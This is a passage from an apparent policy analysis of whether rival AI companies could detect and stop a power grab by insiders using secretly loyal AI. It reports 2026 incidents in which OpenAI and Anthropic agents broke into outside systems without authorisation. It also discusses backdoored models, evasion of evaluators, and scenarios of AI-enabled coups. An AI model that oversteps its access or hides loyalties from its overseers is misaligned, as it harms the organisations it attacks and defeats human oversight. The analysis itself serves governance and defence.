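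Most of this work is also aimed at something other than a power grab. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, but a model secretly loyal to the chief executive would be carrying out the intentions of the developer's most senior person. Apollo's team could still come across such a model, because the team will see selected training data and records of interventions during training. METR's broader agreement with Anthropic covers incidents and company practices as well as models.

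Embedded evaluators, unlike a near-peer rival, don't have a frontier model of their own. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July (the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI). There was so much material that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A rival could help by giving the evaluators its best model to work with, and it wouldn't need access to the company's secrets to do so.

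### How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

In 2026, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems without permission during training or testing. These incidents were not power grabs, and nobody is known to have directed the agents to attack anyone. But the incidents are some of the best evidence on how long it can take to discover what powerful AI inside a company has been doing.

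| Incident | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 3 days after the attack ended, then 4 more |
| OpenAI agents accessed a government portal for Medicare, a public health insurance scheme | June | OpenAI learned of it in August | About 2 months |
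| Claude models breached three organisations during security tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Up to 4 months |

The last delay in the table is measured up to the public disclosure, so Anthropic may have known sooner. The Hugging Face attack also had a longer history than the table shows. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the problem began about two months before OpenAI disclosed it, when models in training found out how to get unauthorised access to the internet.

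No rival developer is known to have found any of these incidents first. Hugging Face, which isn't a frontier developer, noticed the July attack because it was the victim. Insiders who were training a secretly loyal model or designing weapons inside their own data centres would not yet have a victim to raise the alarm. There may also be many incidents that outsiders know little about. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet.

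OpenAI had strong reasons to want to know what its agents were doing, and it had their logs. A rival looking for a deliberate plot would lack that access, and the plotters would be trying to hide it, which suggests longer delays than those in the table. But a plot that needed officials, soldiers or suppliers would give more people a chance to notice than a three-day attack would, and developers have improved their monitoring since the summer.

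A two-month delay in noticing might not matter much at the present rate of progress, but it would matter a great deal during a burst like the one described earlier, in which the leader progresses at nine times normal speed and a rival starts four months behind. The capability gap then grows by eight months' worth of progress every month. It would still be less than six months if the rival noticed after a week, but would reach 20 months if the rival took two months to notice.

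## Whether rivals could and would act against it

Even if a rival notices a power grab and has AI nearly as good as the leader's, it has no police or soldiers and no right to enter the leader's data centres. It would have to act almost entirely through other people, such as judges, generals or the engineers who run vulnerable networks. Its chances of stopping the power grab depend on whether those people cooperate and how long they take.

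### What a rival could do

A rival could publish what it knows within a few hours. Doing so could undermine the plotters' announcement of victory, which works only if nobody openly objects.

But the rival needs evidence that outsiders can check. If it has found the rare inputs that trigger a backdoor, it can publish them, and anyone with access to the model can try them. If it has only noticed a jump in the leader's abilities or heard a former employee's story, readers may suspect that it just wants to damage a competitor. A weak accusation can also do harm by warning the plotters, who might delete records or move sooner, and by making the next warning easier to dismiss.

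A rival could instead go to the state, which can search offices, seize computers and arrest people. Officials might act within days if they believed the warning and had legal grounds, but a contested court case could last for years. Officials would also have to understand the evidence. Davidson and colleagues want governments to build technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature. Expertise in the legislature would give a rival someone else to tell if the president's office were part of the plot.

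A late warning to the state may be worse than none. In a scenario from the same report, a company automates its workforce and builds a huge number of factories and robots before the government tries to break it up. The chief executive responds by ordering the robots to make an army of tiny drones. If a rival had warned the government while the company still depended on human staff and outside suppliers, it could have acted with much less risk.

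How quickly a rival could supply defenders with comparable AI depends on what the defenders already have. A ministry with a contract and secure computers could start using a stronger model within hours, but one without them might need many months to negotiate terms, get security clearances and train people. If the defenders had few chips, the rival might also have to lend them much of its own computing power. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing AI's general abilities in analysis and strategy widely, with the public if possible. If that is too dangerous, they would still give access to many people inside the companies, their auditors, and the executive and legislative branches.

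Another company's AI would be especially useful to people who have been taking advice from the leading company's AI. If that AI were secretly loyal to someone, it could give that person's opponents misleading advice on technical and strategic questions. A general who asked a rival's model the same questions would have some chance of noticing the deception.

A rival's AI could also help repair vulnerable software before the leader's insiders exploited it. Finding the flaws might take only hours, but engineers would then have to make sure each repair didn't break anything else and install it on equipment that might be at sea. The owners would also have to show the rival their code. Davidson and colleagues want this work to happen before powerful AI is widely deployed, starting with AI projects, governments and essential infrastructure. They also want several people, assisted by AI, to monitor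 the work closely. That seems wise, because a list of flaws in a country's weapons would also help an attacker.

A rival that supplies something the leader needs could stop supplying it. A cloud company such as Google, which rents chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, can cut off a customer in minutes. Losing those chips could interrupt a secret training run or shrink the AI workforce behind a plot. A cutoff could also disconnect every business that uses the leader's products, so the cloud company would need to be very confident that there was a plot before breaking the contract. This would achieve little against a leader that owned its data centres.

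Rivals could also refuse to work for a government that insiders had taken over. This kind of pressure has worked before; in the AXRP interview, Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that gave up power after widespread dissatisfaction with its rule. But the pressure would be weaker against insiders who could replace uncooperative people with their own company's AI, and they would have little need for a rival's. Davidson also worries that refusing to sell AI to autocratic governments would only delay a coup there, since China might eventually sell them its own.

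If nobody had prepared, only publication and the withdrawal of chips could have much effect within days. Most of the work on the other measures would have to happen before anyone suspected a plot. If the leading company's progress had already sped up, a ministry that still had to negotiate a contract might not get its new AI until after the insiders had succeeded.

### When equally good AI is not enough

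Two sides with equally good AI don't necessarily have equal chances, because an attacker who wants to get into a weapons network needs only one way in, while the defender has to close all of them.

Suppose a network has 100 flaws and each side's AI can find 90 of them. The defender searches first and repairs everything it finds, leaving ten. If both AIs find the same flaws, the attacker will find none of the ten. If each AI's successes are unrelated to the other's, the attacker can expect to find nine. In either case, the two AIs could have the same score on a hacking benchmark.

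This gives defenders a good reason to use models from several companies. A second model that found 90% of the flaws, independently of the first, would leave about one of the remaining ten. Defenders could even use the leader's own released model, although a secretly loyal one might not report the flaws its master wanted to use.

Defenders have some advantages. They can read their own source code, search it for flaws before the system goes into service, and disconnect the system if they suspect an attack. But an attacker can use a flaw minutes after finding it, while a defender who finds it at the same moment still has to write, test and install a repair.

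Physical attacks can be even harder to stop. Someone with a swarm of small drones can choose when and where to strike, while the defenders may have to protect every minister and commander all the time. A rival's AI might design a good defence, but people or robots would still have to build and deploy it.

A rival might try to stop the plot by breaking into the leading company's computers, but that would be much the same crime it accused the leading company of planning. Davidson and colleagues warn that defensive uses of AI can look very similar to offensive ones, so officials who had to decide within hours which company was attacking the country might choose the wrong one.

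A rival has no authority over the government's robots or offices, even if it has the best AI. But Davidson accepts that if people still work in an institution and use AI as an assistant, they could switch to another company's model. They would keep their legal powers, so an office with a thousand officials could resist in ways that a fully automated one couldn't. He thinks the people best placed to switch in the armed forces would be those who buy and set up the software, not those who do strategic analysis during a crisis.

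### Supplying half of a military

A rival would be much better placed to stop a coup if its AI already ran part of the armed forces. Davidson says that if half the military runs on another company's AI, it becomes "much less clear" that insiders could pull off a coup. Insiders planning one would probably try to get their systems into the military faster than competitors. Having to rush might deter them if they doubted the AI's loyalty, because the weapons could turn on them. Davidson finds this only somewhat reassuring, since he expects companies to spread their AI widely anyway.

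However, a rival that controls half the military might still be unable to stop a power grab. Davidson also says that having 10% of the AI systems secretly loyal could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The rival's half would be no obstacle if it waited for orders and the people who should give them were under arrest. But if it attacked whatever it judged to be a coup, it could start a battle by mistake.

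Instead of dividing the machines between two companies, a military could put both companies' AI in every machine, with one steering and the other able to shut it down. Suppose each company's system has a 5% chance of being secretly loyal to its own insiders, and these chances are independent. The risks under the two arrangements are then quite different:

| Arrangement | Chance that one company's insiders could use half the machines or more | Chance that one company's insiders could paralyse every machine |
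|---|---|---|
| Each company runs half the machines | 9.75% | 0% |
| Every machine needs both companies' AI to act | 0% | 9.75% |

If both systems were disloyal (a 0.25% chance), the two groups of insiders could use all the machines under either arrangement, but only if they worked together. Requiring both systems therefore makes it much harder to turn the army against the state. But insiders with a small force of their own might only need to paralyse the army. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a president hacks the military's AI, disables some of it, and uses the rest to impose martial law.

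The 5% figure is only for illustration, and the chances might not be independent. If both companies used the same AI to help design their systems, one secret loyalty could end up in both.

Davidson and colleagues recommend using AI from several independent projects to design and develop military systems as well as to run them. If one company's models were much better at military research than anyone else's, they might design most of a country's autonomous weapons. Working in a hurry, they might reuse the same software and techniques, so a few flaws could let an attacker into most of the weapons. An army that bought its drones from five manufacturers could still have this problem if all five used the same AI to design them.

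Having several suppliers also gives little protection if everyone prefers the same one. In another of the report's scenarios, officers can get strategic advice from several companies' AI, but most use the best one. A group of high-ranking officials hacks into it and has it tell all its users at once that a coup has broad support and has already happened. To prevent this, a military might have to make some staff use other companies' AI and accept slightly worse advice.

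More suppliers also mean more companies whose insiders could misuse their position. Filan brings up Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of a Russian mercenary force, who started a march on Moscow and then gave up. Russia's government had let him build that force because it was useful.

### Who would act first?

Every rival that valued its independence would benefit if someone stopped a power grab, but whoever acted would bear most of the risk. An accuser might face lawsuits, lose an important supplier, or suffer retaliation if the plot succeeded anyway. Even if no rival wanted to join the leader, each might hope another would act instead.

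The simplest model ignores that temptation. If each rival acts with a fixed probability p, regardless of what the others do, the chance that all n of them do nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 50%, this comes to 75% for two rivals, 88% for three and 97% for five. More rivals always help.

The volunteer's dilemma, a game the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985, leads to the opposite conclusion. As Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke describe it, several players learn at the same moment of a task that needs at least one volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone benefits, but only the volunteers bear the burden.

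Let b be the benefit to each player and c the cost of volunteering. A volunteer gets b − c for certain. A player who stays passive gets b only if somebody else volunteers. If each of the other n − 1 players stays passive with probability q, the chance that somebody volunteers is 1 − q^(n − 1). Players will volunteer some of the time and stay passive the rest of the time only if both choices are equally good on average:

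b − c = b × (1 − q^(n − 1)).

Solving this gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)). The chance that all n players stay passive is qⁿ, or

(c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

In the table below, the cost is a fifth of the benefit. With two rivals, each acts with a probability of 80%. The last column shows what would happen if that probability stayed at 80% as the number of rivals grew.

| Number of rivals | Chance that each one acts in the volunteer's dilemma | Chance that nobody acts in the volunteer's dilemma | Chance that nobody acts if each one's probability stays at 80% |
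|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 0.03% |

*Let George Do It* gives the general result that, in Diekmann's game, the chance that nobody volunteers rises with the size of the group. In this example, that chance would approach 20% with a very large number of rivals.

The models differ on how an extra rival affects the others. If p is fixed, the extra rival only adds another chance that someone will act. In the volunteer's dilemma, it also makes the others more willing to leave the job to someone else, enough that the overall chance of anyone acting falls.

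A fixed probability is more realistic if companies act on principle or follow a rule they made earlier, such as always reporting a suspected coup to the authorities. It is also more realistic if each company thinks it alone has noticed the plot, because it then can't expect another company to act instead. The volunteer's dilemma is more realistic if the evidence is public and all the rivals know that the others have seen it.

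Even then, the game leaves out some things that would help AI companies. Its players have to decide at the same time, without talking, while the heads of AI companies can phone each other and see whether anyone has made an accusation. If nobody has, one of them can still do so a few days later. That delay would be serious mainly if the leading company's AI were improving very quickly.

The companies also differ in how much they would lose by acting. If the plotters were at Google, a competitor that rented Google's chips would risk more by accusing them than a company with its own data centres. If everyone expects the company with the least to lose to act, and it does, the others can safely stay out. This is also an equilibrium of Diekmann's game, and in that equilibrium someone always acts. Rivals could make this outcome more likely by agreeing beforehand who would report what.

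A company that exposed a coup plot at its main competitor might also gain something other rivals wouldn't, because it would probably win many of that competitor's customers. If those customers were worth more than the cost of acting, the company would have no reason to wait for someone else to act. But the potential profit would also give it a motive to exaggerate, and officials would know this.

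Doubt about the evidence probably matters more than the number of rivals. Suppose each rival thinks there is only a 30% chance that the plot is real. The average benefit of acting falls to 30% of b, but the cost stays the same, so the ratio of cost to benefit rises from 0.2 to 0.67. With three rivals, the chance that nobody acts rises from 9% to 54%. If they put the chance that the plot is real below 20%, the cost of acting exceeds the average benefit, and none of them will act.

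Both models assume that one volunteer is enough. That is reasonable for publishing evidence or alerting the state, but not for a boycott, which can fail if a single supplier keeps selling. If each supplier independently has an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is 64% with two suppliers and 33% with five. So having more rivals could make an accusation more likely but a complete boycott less likely.

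### Evidence from rival armed forces

Governments have often protected themselves from coups by keeping several independent armed forces, such as a regular army, a presidential guard and a militarised police, so that none can seize power alone. This practice, called counterbalancing, is probably the closest thing to historical evidence about whether rival AI developers could stop a company's insiders.

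In *Preventing Coups d’état* (2018), the political scientist Erica De Bruin studied counterbalancing using sixteen case studies and data on security forces in many countries over time. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who used it. She has also published a dataset of state security forces from 1960 to 2010, described in *Mapping coercive institutions* (De Bruin, 2021).

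De Bruin found that counterbalancing depends more on some soldiers having a reason to resist a coup than on commanders of separate forces rarely meeting, which makes it hard for them to plan one together. Members of a presidential guard, for example, have a lot to lose if the regular army takes over, because the new rulers might disband the guard. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, reports that 12 of the 16 coup attempts in the case studies failed, though 16 is too few to give a reliable failure rate. Overall, nearly half of coup attempts succeed. De Bruin also found that military strength was only weakly related to counterbalancing and to coup success, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

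However, counterbalancing did not reduce the number of coup attempts, and the odds of an attempt were higher in the year after a ruler created a new security force. This may be because existing soldiers resent the new force, but rulers might also create one because they already fear a coup, and De Bruin acknowledges that the data can't rule this out. The risk rose after rulers created militias and intelligence services, but did not clearly rise after they created presidential guards or militarised police.

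In *Trading coups for civil war*, Powell (2014) cites his earlier finding that coup-proofing, a broader term that covers such measures, makes coup attempts both less likely and less successful. The evidence on deterrence is therefore mixed. If De Bruin is right, people might still attempt coups that other forces will probably defeat, which makes it less likely that close rivals would deter a company's insiders.

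Resistance can also turn a coup into a war. De Bruin's book contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with an attempt in 1965 that escalated into civil war. Such escalation is uncommon, but De Bruin finds it more likely if the country has an armed counterweight.

Powell examined the danger of civil conflict more generally, using data on 49 African states from 1970 to 2000. He counted the ground forces in each country that could realistically stop a coup, and looked for new conflicts between the government and another group that killed at least 25 people in a year. The predicted risk rose steeply with the number of forces, when he held the other factors in his model at their median values:

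| Ground forces able to stop a coup | Chance of a new civil conflict each year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 5.9% |

Each additional force multiplies the odds of a new conflict by about 1.7. But this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval that runs from almost no increase to roughly a tripling of the odds. Countries whose rulers fear coups may also be more prone to civil war for other reasons, although Powell controlled for several of these, including poverty, mountainous terrain and coup attempts in the same year.

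Powell's explanation is that measures against coups leave the regular army too weak to deal with rebels. Rulers keep their best troops away from the fighting, and some forbid branches of the military to communicate with each other. In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the air force accidentally bombed the government's own soldiers. Powell's figures therefore don't measure the risk that one counterweight will fight another, and they shouldn't be applied to a country with four AI companies.

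AI companies resemble counterweights in having a motive to resist, which De Bruin found mattered most. Each company has its own leadership and could expect that a competitor's insiders, if they seized power, would close it down or take it over.

Even with a reason to resist, a rival AI company lacks a presidential guard's guns. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, a 2020 interview, De Bruin explains that counterbalancing forces report to the regime outside the military chain of command and have access to the centres of power that coup plotters target, so that they can intercept the plotters. An AI company is also outside the chain of command, but it has no forces at those centres. Powell's count of counterweights excludes even navies and air forces if they have no ground soldiers, because they have little chance of stopping a coup. By that standard, rival AI companies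 would not count either.

Rival companies would resemble De Bruin's counterweights much more closely if their AI ran weapons. If one company's systems controlled the army's vehicles and another's controlled a separate guard force, each might be able to block the other, as De Bruin's counterweights do. But the danger of escalation might also be greater than in De Bruin's cases, because soldiers are reluctant to shoot at each other and machines would lack that reluctance unless someone had designed it into them.

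Bringing in a second supplier could be dangerous. If one company already ran most of an army, insiders tempted to seize power would know that their opportunity was about to disappear. Autocrats who divide their armed forces similarly risk retaliation from the military, and *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) draws on research suggesting that whether they succeed depends on timing. A government that wants several suppliers would therefore probably do better to start with them than to add a second once the first is indispensable.

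## Whether rivals would join in or try to seize power first

A rival company that could resist a power grab might instead help with it in return for a share of the gains. Or its leaders might fear another company's insiders so much that they try to seize power first.

### Opposing a rising power or joining it

International relations scholars have long studied a similar choice by countries. A country balances when it joins the weaker side against a rising power, and bandwagons when it joins the stronger side. Kenneth Waltz expected countries to balance because he thought they care more about keeping their position than about gaining as much power as possible, and so prefer the weaker of two coalitions (quoted in Schweller 1994, *Bandwagoning for Profit*).

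Stephen Walt refined this by arguing that countries balance against whoever threatens them most, and that the threat depends on intentions as well as strength. In his studies of the Middle East and Southwest Asia, countries balanced against a threatening power far more often than they sided with it (bandwagoning). He thought balancing was most likely when the threatened country was strong enough to affect the result, had allies available, and was still unsure who would win.

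Schweller objects that Walt studied only countries facing a serious threat, and so left out those that joined the stronger side for gain. Mussolini declared war on France in 1940, and Stalin entered the war against Japan in 1945, mainly for the spoils. On this view, countries balance to avoid losses and bandwagon to make gains, so they may bandwagon even when nobody threatens them.

A near-peer rival looks like one of Walt's threatened countries, because it would probably lose its independence if the leader's insiders seized power. A chip maker or cloud company has less to fear, since it could hope to keep selling to whoever won. This weakens the check, because cutting off the leader's chips is one of the few measures that might work within days.

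A simple calculation shows how the conditions interact. Let the rival's present position be worth 1, and suppose it ends up with nothing if it resists and loses, or if it joins a plot that fails. The plot succeeds with probability p if the rival joins and q if it resists. The leader's insiders promise a reward worth v, and keep the promise with probability k. Joining is then better than resisting if

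p × k × v > 1 − q.

The table shows how likely the insiders must be to keep their promise before joining pays.

| Rival | Plot succeeds if it resists (q) | Plot succeeds if it joins (p) | Needed if the reward equals its present position | Needed if the reward is worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10% | 60% | Joining never pays | 75% |
| Middling | 50% | 80% | 63% | 31% |
| Weak | 85% | 90% | 17% | 8% |

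The probabilities are invented, and the calculation leaves out the option of waiting for someone else to act. But it suggests that a rival's willingness to resist depends partly on how close it is to the leader. A company that has fallen far behind can do little to stop the plot, so it may prefer even an unreliable promise to certain defeat. A burst of progress at the leading company could therefore make its rivals both less able and less willing to resist.

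Some scholars make a similar argument about countries. *Revisionist Economic Prebalancers and Status Quo Bandwagoners* (Campbell, 2014), an undergraduate thesis, describes their idea of a "unipolar threshold", beyond which one state is so powerful that others stop balancing against it and engage in a form of bandwagoning. Coup plotters who announce victory early are trying to create the impression that they are already too powerful to oppose, whether or not they have won.

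Rivals may also resist too late. Robert Kaufman argues that democracies were slow to balance against Hitler because of their domestic politics. Walt replies that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939, when he occupied the rest of the Czech lands. If Walt is right, rivals might respond well to an obvious coup but poorly to an executive who gains control gradually, because the executive's intentions might never become clear.

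### Whether the winners would keep their promises

Someone who joins a power grab relies on a promise that no court could enforce afterwards. Hitler and Stalin signed a pact in August 1939 that divided eastern Europe between them, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union 22 months later.

Dictators have usually had to keep some promises, because they need generals, officials and business leaders to go on working for them. Davidson and colleagues argue that automation would remove this need, so a new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI systems. In the calculation above, that makes k very small. A rival might bring data centres and a good model to the plot, but a partner that controlled the state could take both.

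This seems to be the best reason to expect rivals not to join. However, it requires their leaders to think beyond the plot's success, and they may believe they'll be the exception. The plotters also don't have to win over a whole company. They could pay one executive, possibly in advance, to delay a warning or keep the chips running.

Two companies might also make their promises credible by building AI systems that act only with both leaders' approval and by inspecting each other's work. Companies with similar technology would be better at this than companies with unequal technology, so a small gap between rivals could make collusion easier. But each would have to worry that the other had built a secret loyalty into the shared system, and the experiments described earlier suggest that secret loyalties are difficult to find.

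### Striking first

An executive who doesn't want anyone to seize power might still consider trying if a competitor seemed about to do it. Suppose the executive values the present balance at 1, being in control at 0.8, and either failing or living under the competitor at 0. If a pre-emptive attempt has a 50% chance of success, it is better than waiting only if the executive thinks the competitor is more than 60% likely to seize power. If strong opponents reduce the chance of success to 10%, that threshold rises to 92%.

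Strong rivals deter pre-emptive coup attempts as well as ordinary ones. An executive who fears that a rival will seize power also has safer responses, such as warning the government or helping to protect military networks. Someone who values personal control at 3 rather than 0.8 would attempt a coup on much weaker grounds, and would be using fear of a competitor mostly as an excuse.

Rivals can also put insiders under time pressure. In the eight-month example given earlier, the leader is far ahead at month four, but the follower has nearly caught up by month eight. Insiders who distrusted the follower would know that their best opportunity to seize power was about to disappear, and that the follower might soon have one of its own. If no rival was close behind, they could wait.

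Having more developers also means that more people might try to seize power. The next table assumes that each company's insiders decide independently whether to try and that every attempt has the same chance of success.

| Developers | Chance that each one's insiders try | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that somebody seizes power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% | 7.3% |
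| 3 | 10% | 15% | 4.4% |
| 3, if strong opponents deter attempts | 5% | 15% | 2.2% |
| 3, if fear encourages attempts | 20% | 15% | 8.7% |

With three developers instead of one, the risk falls only if each attempt becomes about a third as likely to succeed, or if people become less likely to try. De Bruin's evidence on counterbalancing is encouraging on the first point but not the second, because coup attempts against divided armed forces failed more often but were no less common.

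No AI company is known to have considered a pre-emptive power grab. But fear of what others might do with AI has encouraged people to build it. OpenAI's founders worried that a single AI might become far more powerful than everything else, and they responded by starting a lab that became another frontier developer. Governments can reason the same way. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the country couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters" (reported by Axios). Racing to build AI is lawful and very different from a coup, but someone who believes that losing the race would be catastrophic has a motive to go further.

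### Shared owners and suppliers

Many AI companies have financial ties to each other, so they are less independent than the argument about rivals assumes. Google competes with Anthropic, rents it chips and owns part of it. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and sells chips to most of the industry.

An investor in two competing AI companies might not want one to accuse the other. Suppose a fund owns $60 billion of the leader's shares and $20 billion of a rival's. If the rival's accusation cut the leader's value by 20% and raised the rival's by 30%, the rival's other shareholders would profit, but the fund would lose $12 billion and gain $6 billion, a net loss of $6 billion. The fund would have to weigh that loss against the risk that a successful plot would make its shares worthless, so the conflict of interest is most serious when the evidence of a plot is doubtful.

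Independent suppliers can also act as a check. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* describes a hypothetical industry in which separate companies make the chips, maintain the operating systems, collect the data, train the models and adapt them to particular uses. Any of the five could slow the others down if it thought AI was becoming dangerous. If one company did everything, other private companies would have much less influence over it.

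AI Impacts would also like competing developers to merge or cooperate, so that they don't race each other. That might make it easier to slow AI down, but it would remove the near-peer rivals this check depends on. Independent suppliers could only partly replace those rivals, because they might stop selling chips to the merged company but probably couldn't audit its models or offer defenders an equally good model.

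An acquisition can also make a neutral institution part of a larger company. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the model-sharing website Hugging Face for almost $13 billion, and promised to keep it open. Nvidia benefits when many people run their own models, because they need chips to do so. But it also depends on the frontier developers as customers, and they or a government could press it to remove a model.

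In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI wanted to avoid a late race that left no time for safety precautions.

This clause would weaken the check from rivals just as the leader's insiders were becoming most powerful. The leader would gain a partner's staff and computing power and have one fewer near-peer rival. The condition about values offers limited protection, because insiders with a secret plan would take care to look responsible. But OpenAI's staff might see more of the project as partners than they would as competitors. The Charter also commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", which would give it grounds to refuse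 if it suspected a plot.

### How the companies coordinated in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. On 28 July, staff from several competing companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Dario Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao.

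The statement's central argument was that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. According to The Decoder, the signatories' personal comments showed that they disagreed about much else.

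The lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws wanted the companies to go further. Their letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Eight days later, on 12 September, Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported his call the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

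OpenAI then confirmed that it was working with rivals on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) says the body is modeled on the one through which the American securities industry oversees brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies planned to set it up without government oversight, by early 2027 if possible.

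The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The journalist 李's Chinese summary of the same report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the companies hadn't decided whether the authority would test models itself. The companies didn't expect it to assess Meta or many open-weight developers at first. Some people in the industry feared it would become a barrier to those competitors.

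The White House Accord of 29 September was less demanding. Its six signatories agreed that companies should monitor their models' capabilities, have an internal team verify the controls, submit to an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the process. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical newsletter article, argues that every signatory already had such controls. The accord is 308 words long and sets no deadlines or penalties.

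In November, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a "Paris call" with six governments. They committed to some independent testing, early warnings of danger, and shutting systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta hadn't signed and that nobody had explained how the signatories would enforce it. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the two companies' leaders separately renewed their calls for stricter rules at the end of the month. Both pointed to pauses their companies had made on their own.

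These initiatives could affect a power grab by insiders, though none was mainly about one. They influence how fast the leader moves, how much rivals know about each other and how free those rivals are to object.

### What competition law allows

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It wouldn't stop a rival acting alone from publishing evidence of a plot, reporting it to the police or pausing its own research. Competitors who jointly decided to pause, or to cut off a company they suspected, would be at greater risk of violating it.

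Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause could fall into this group because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

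The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses if its model fails a safety test, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The risk is low if each company decides for itself, higher if each contracts separately with the same auditor, and highest if all of them sign a binding agreement. The features that would make a pause trustworthy, such as verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

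Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected this argument. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that a professional body's ethical rules against building unsafe AI might still qualify for review under the rule of reason, but doesn't claim they would survive it.

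Officials have been less worried than the companies' lawyers about developers collaborating on safety. Justice Department antitrust chief Stanley Woodward said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no antitrust exemption. When AI companies asked for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining an exemption with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

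In November, most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to publish guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Reassurance from federal officials cannot fully protect companies, because state governments and private plaintiffs can sue too, and private plaintiffs can win triple damages. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have been cautious in discussing how to identify distillation, and that its director testified that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it. In 2024, federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and getting formal advice can take months.

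A bipartisan bill introduced in July would protect companies that share information about certain AI security risks or coordinate delays to address them. The companies would have to prove good faith and notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. Just Security supports the bill, but its writers helped develop the underlying proposal. The covered risks include offensive cyber weapons and loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI, but not a power grab by a company's insiders. Rivals that suspected such a power grab might therefore have to describe it as a hacking threat to be sure of protection.

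Congress could instead impose the safety rules, so that companies wouldn't need to agree on them. Anthropic's draft bill would require outside reviews and let a federal judge halt a model in extreme cases. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A judge might not be able to halt a model that faithfully helped its developer's chief executive take over a government unless it used one of those methods. According to Tam's overview of AI safety rules, *United States*, no federal proposal of this kind had become law by late November.

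European Union law is more flexible in one way but broader in another, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Companies can therefore break it by coordinating informally. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that EU officials think exchanging information can be enough for a violation in cases about pricing algorithms. Article 101 specifically mentions limits on technical development, and a pause would be such a limit.

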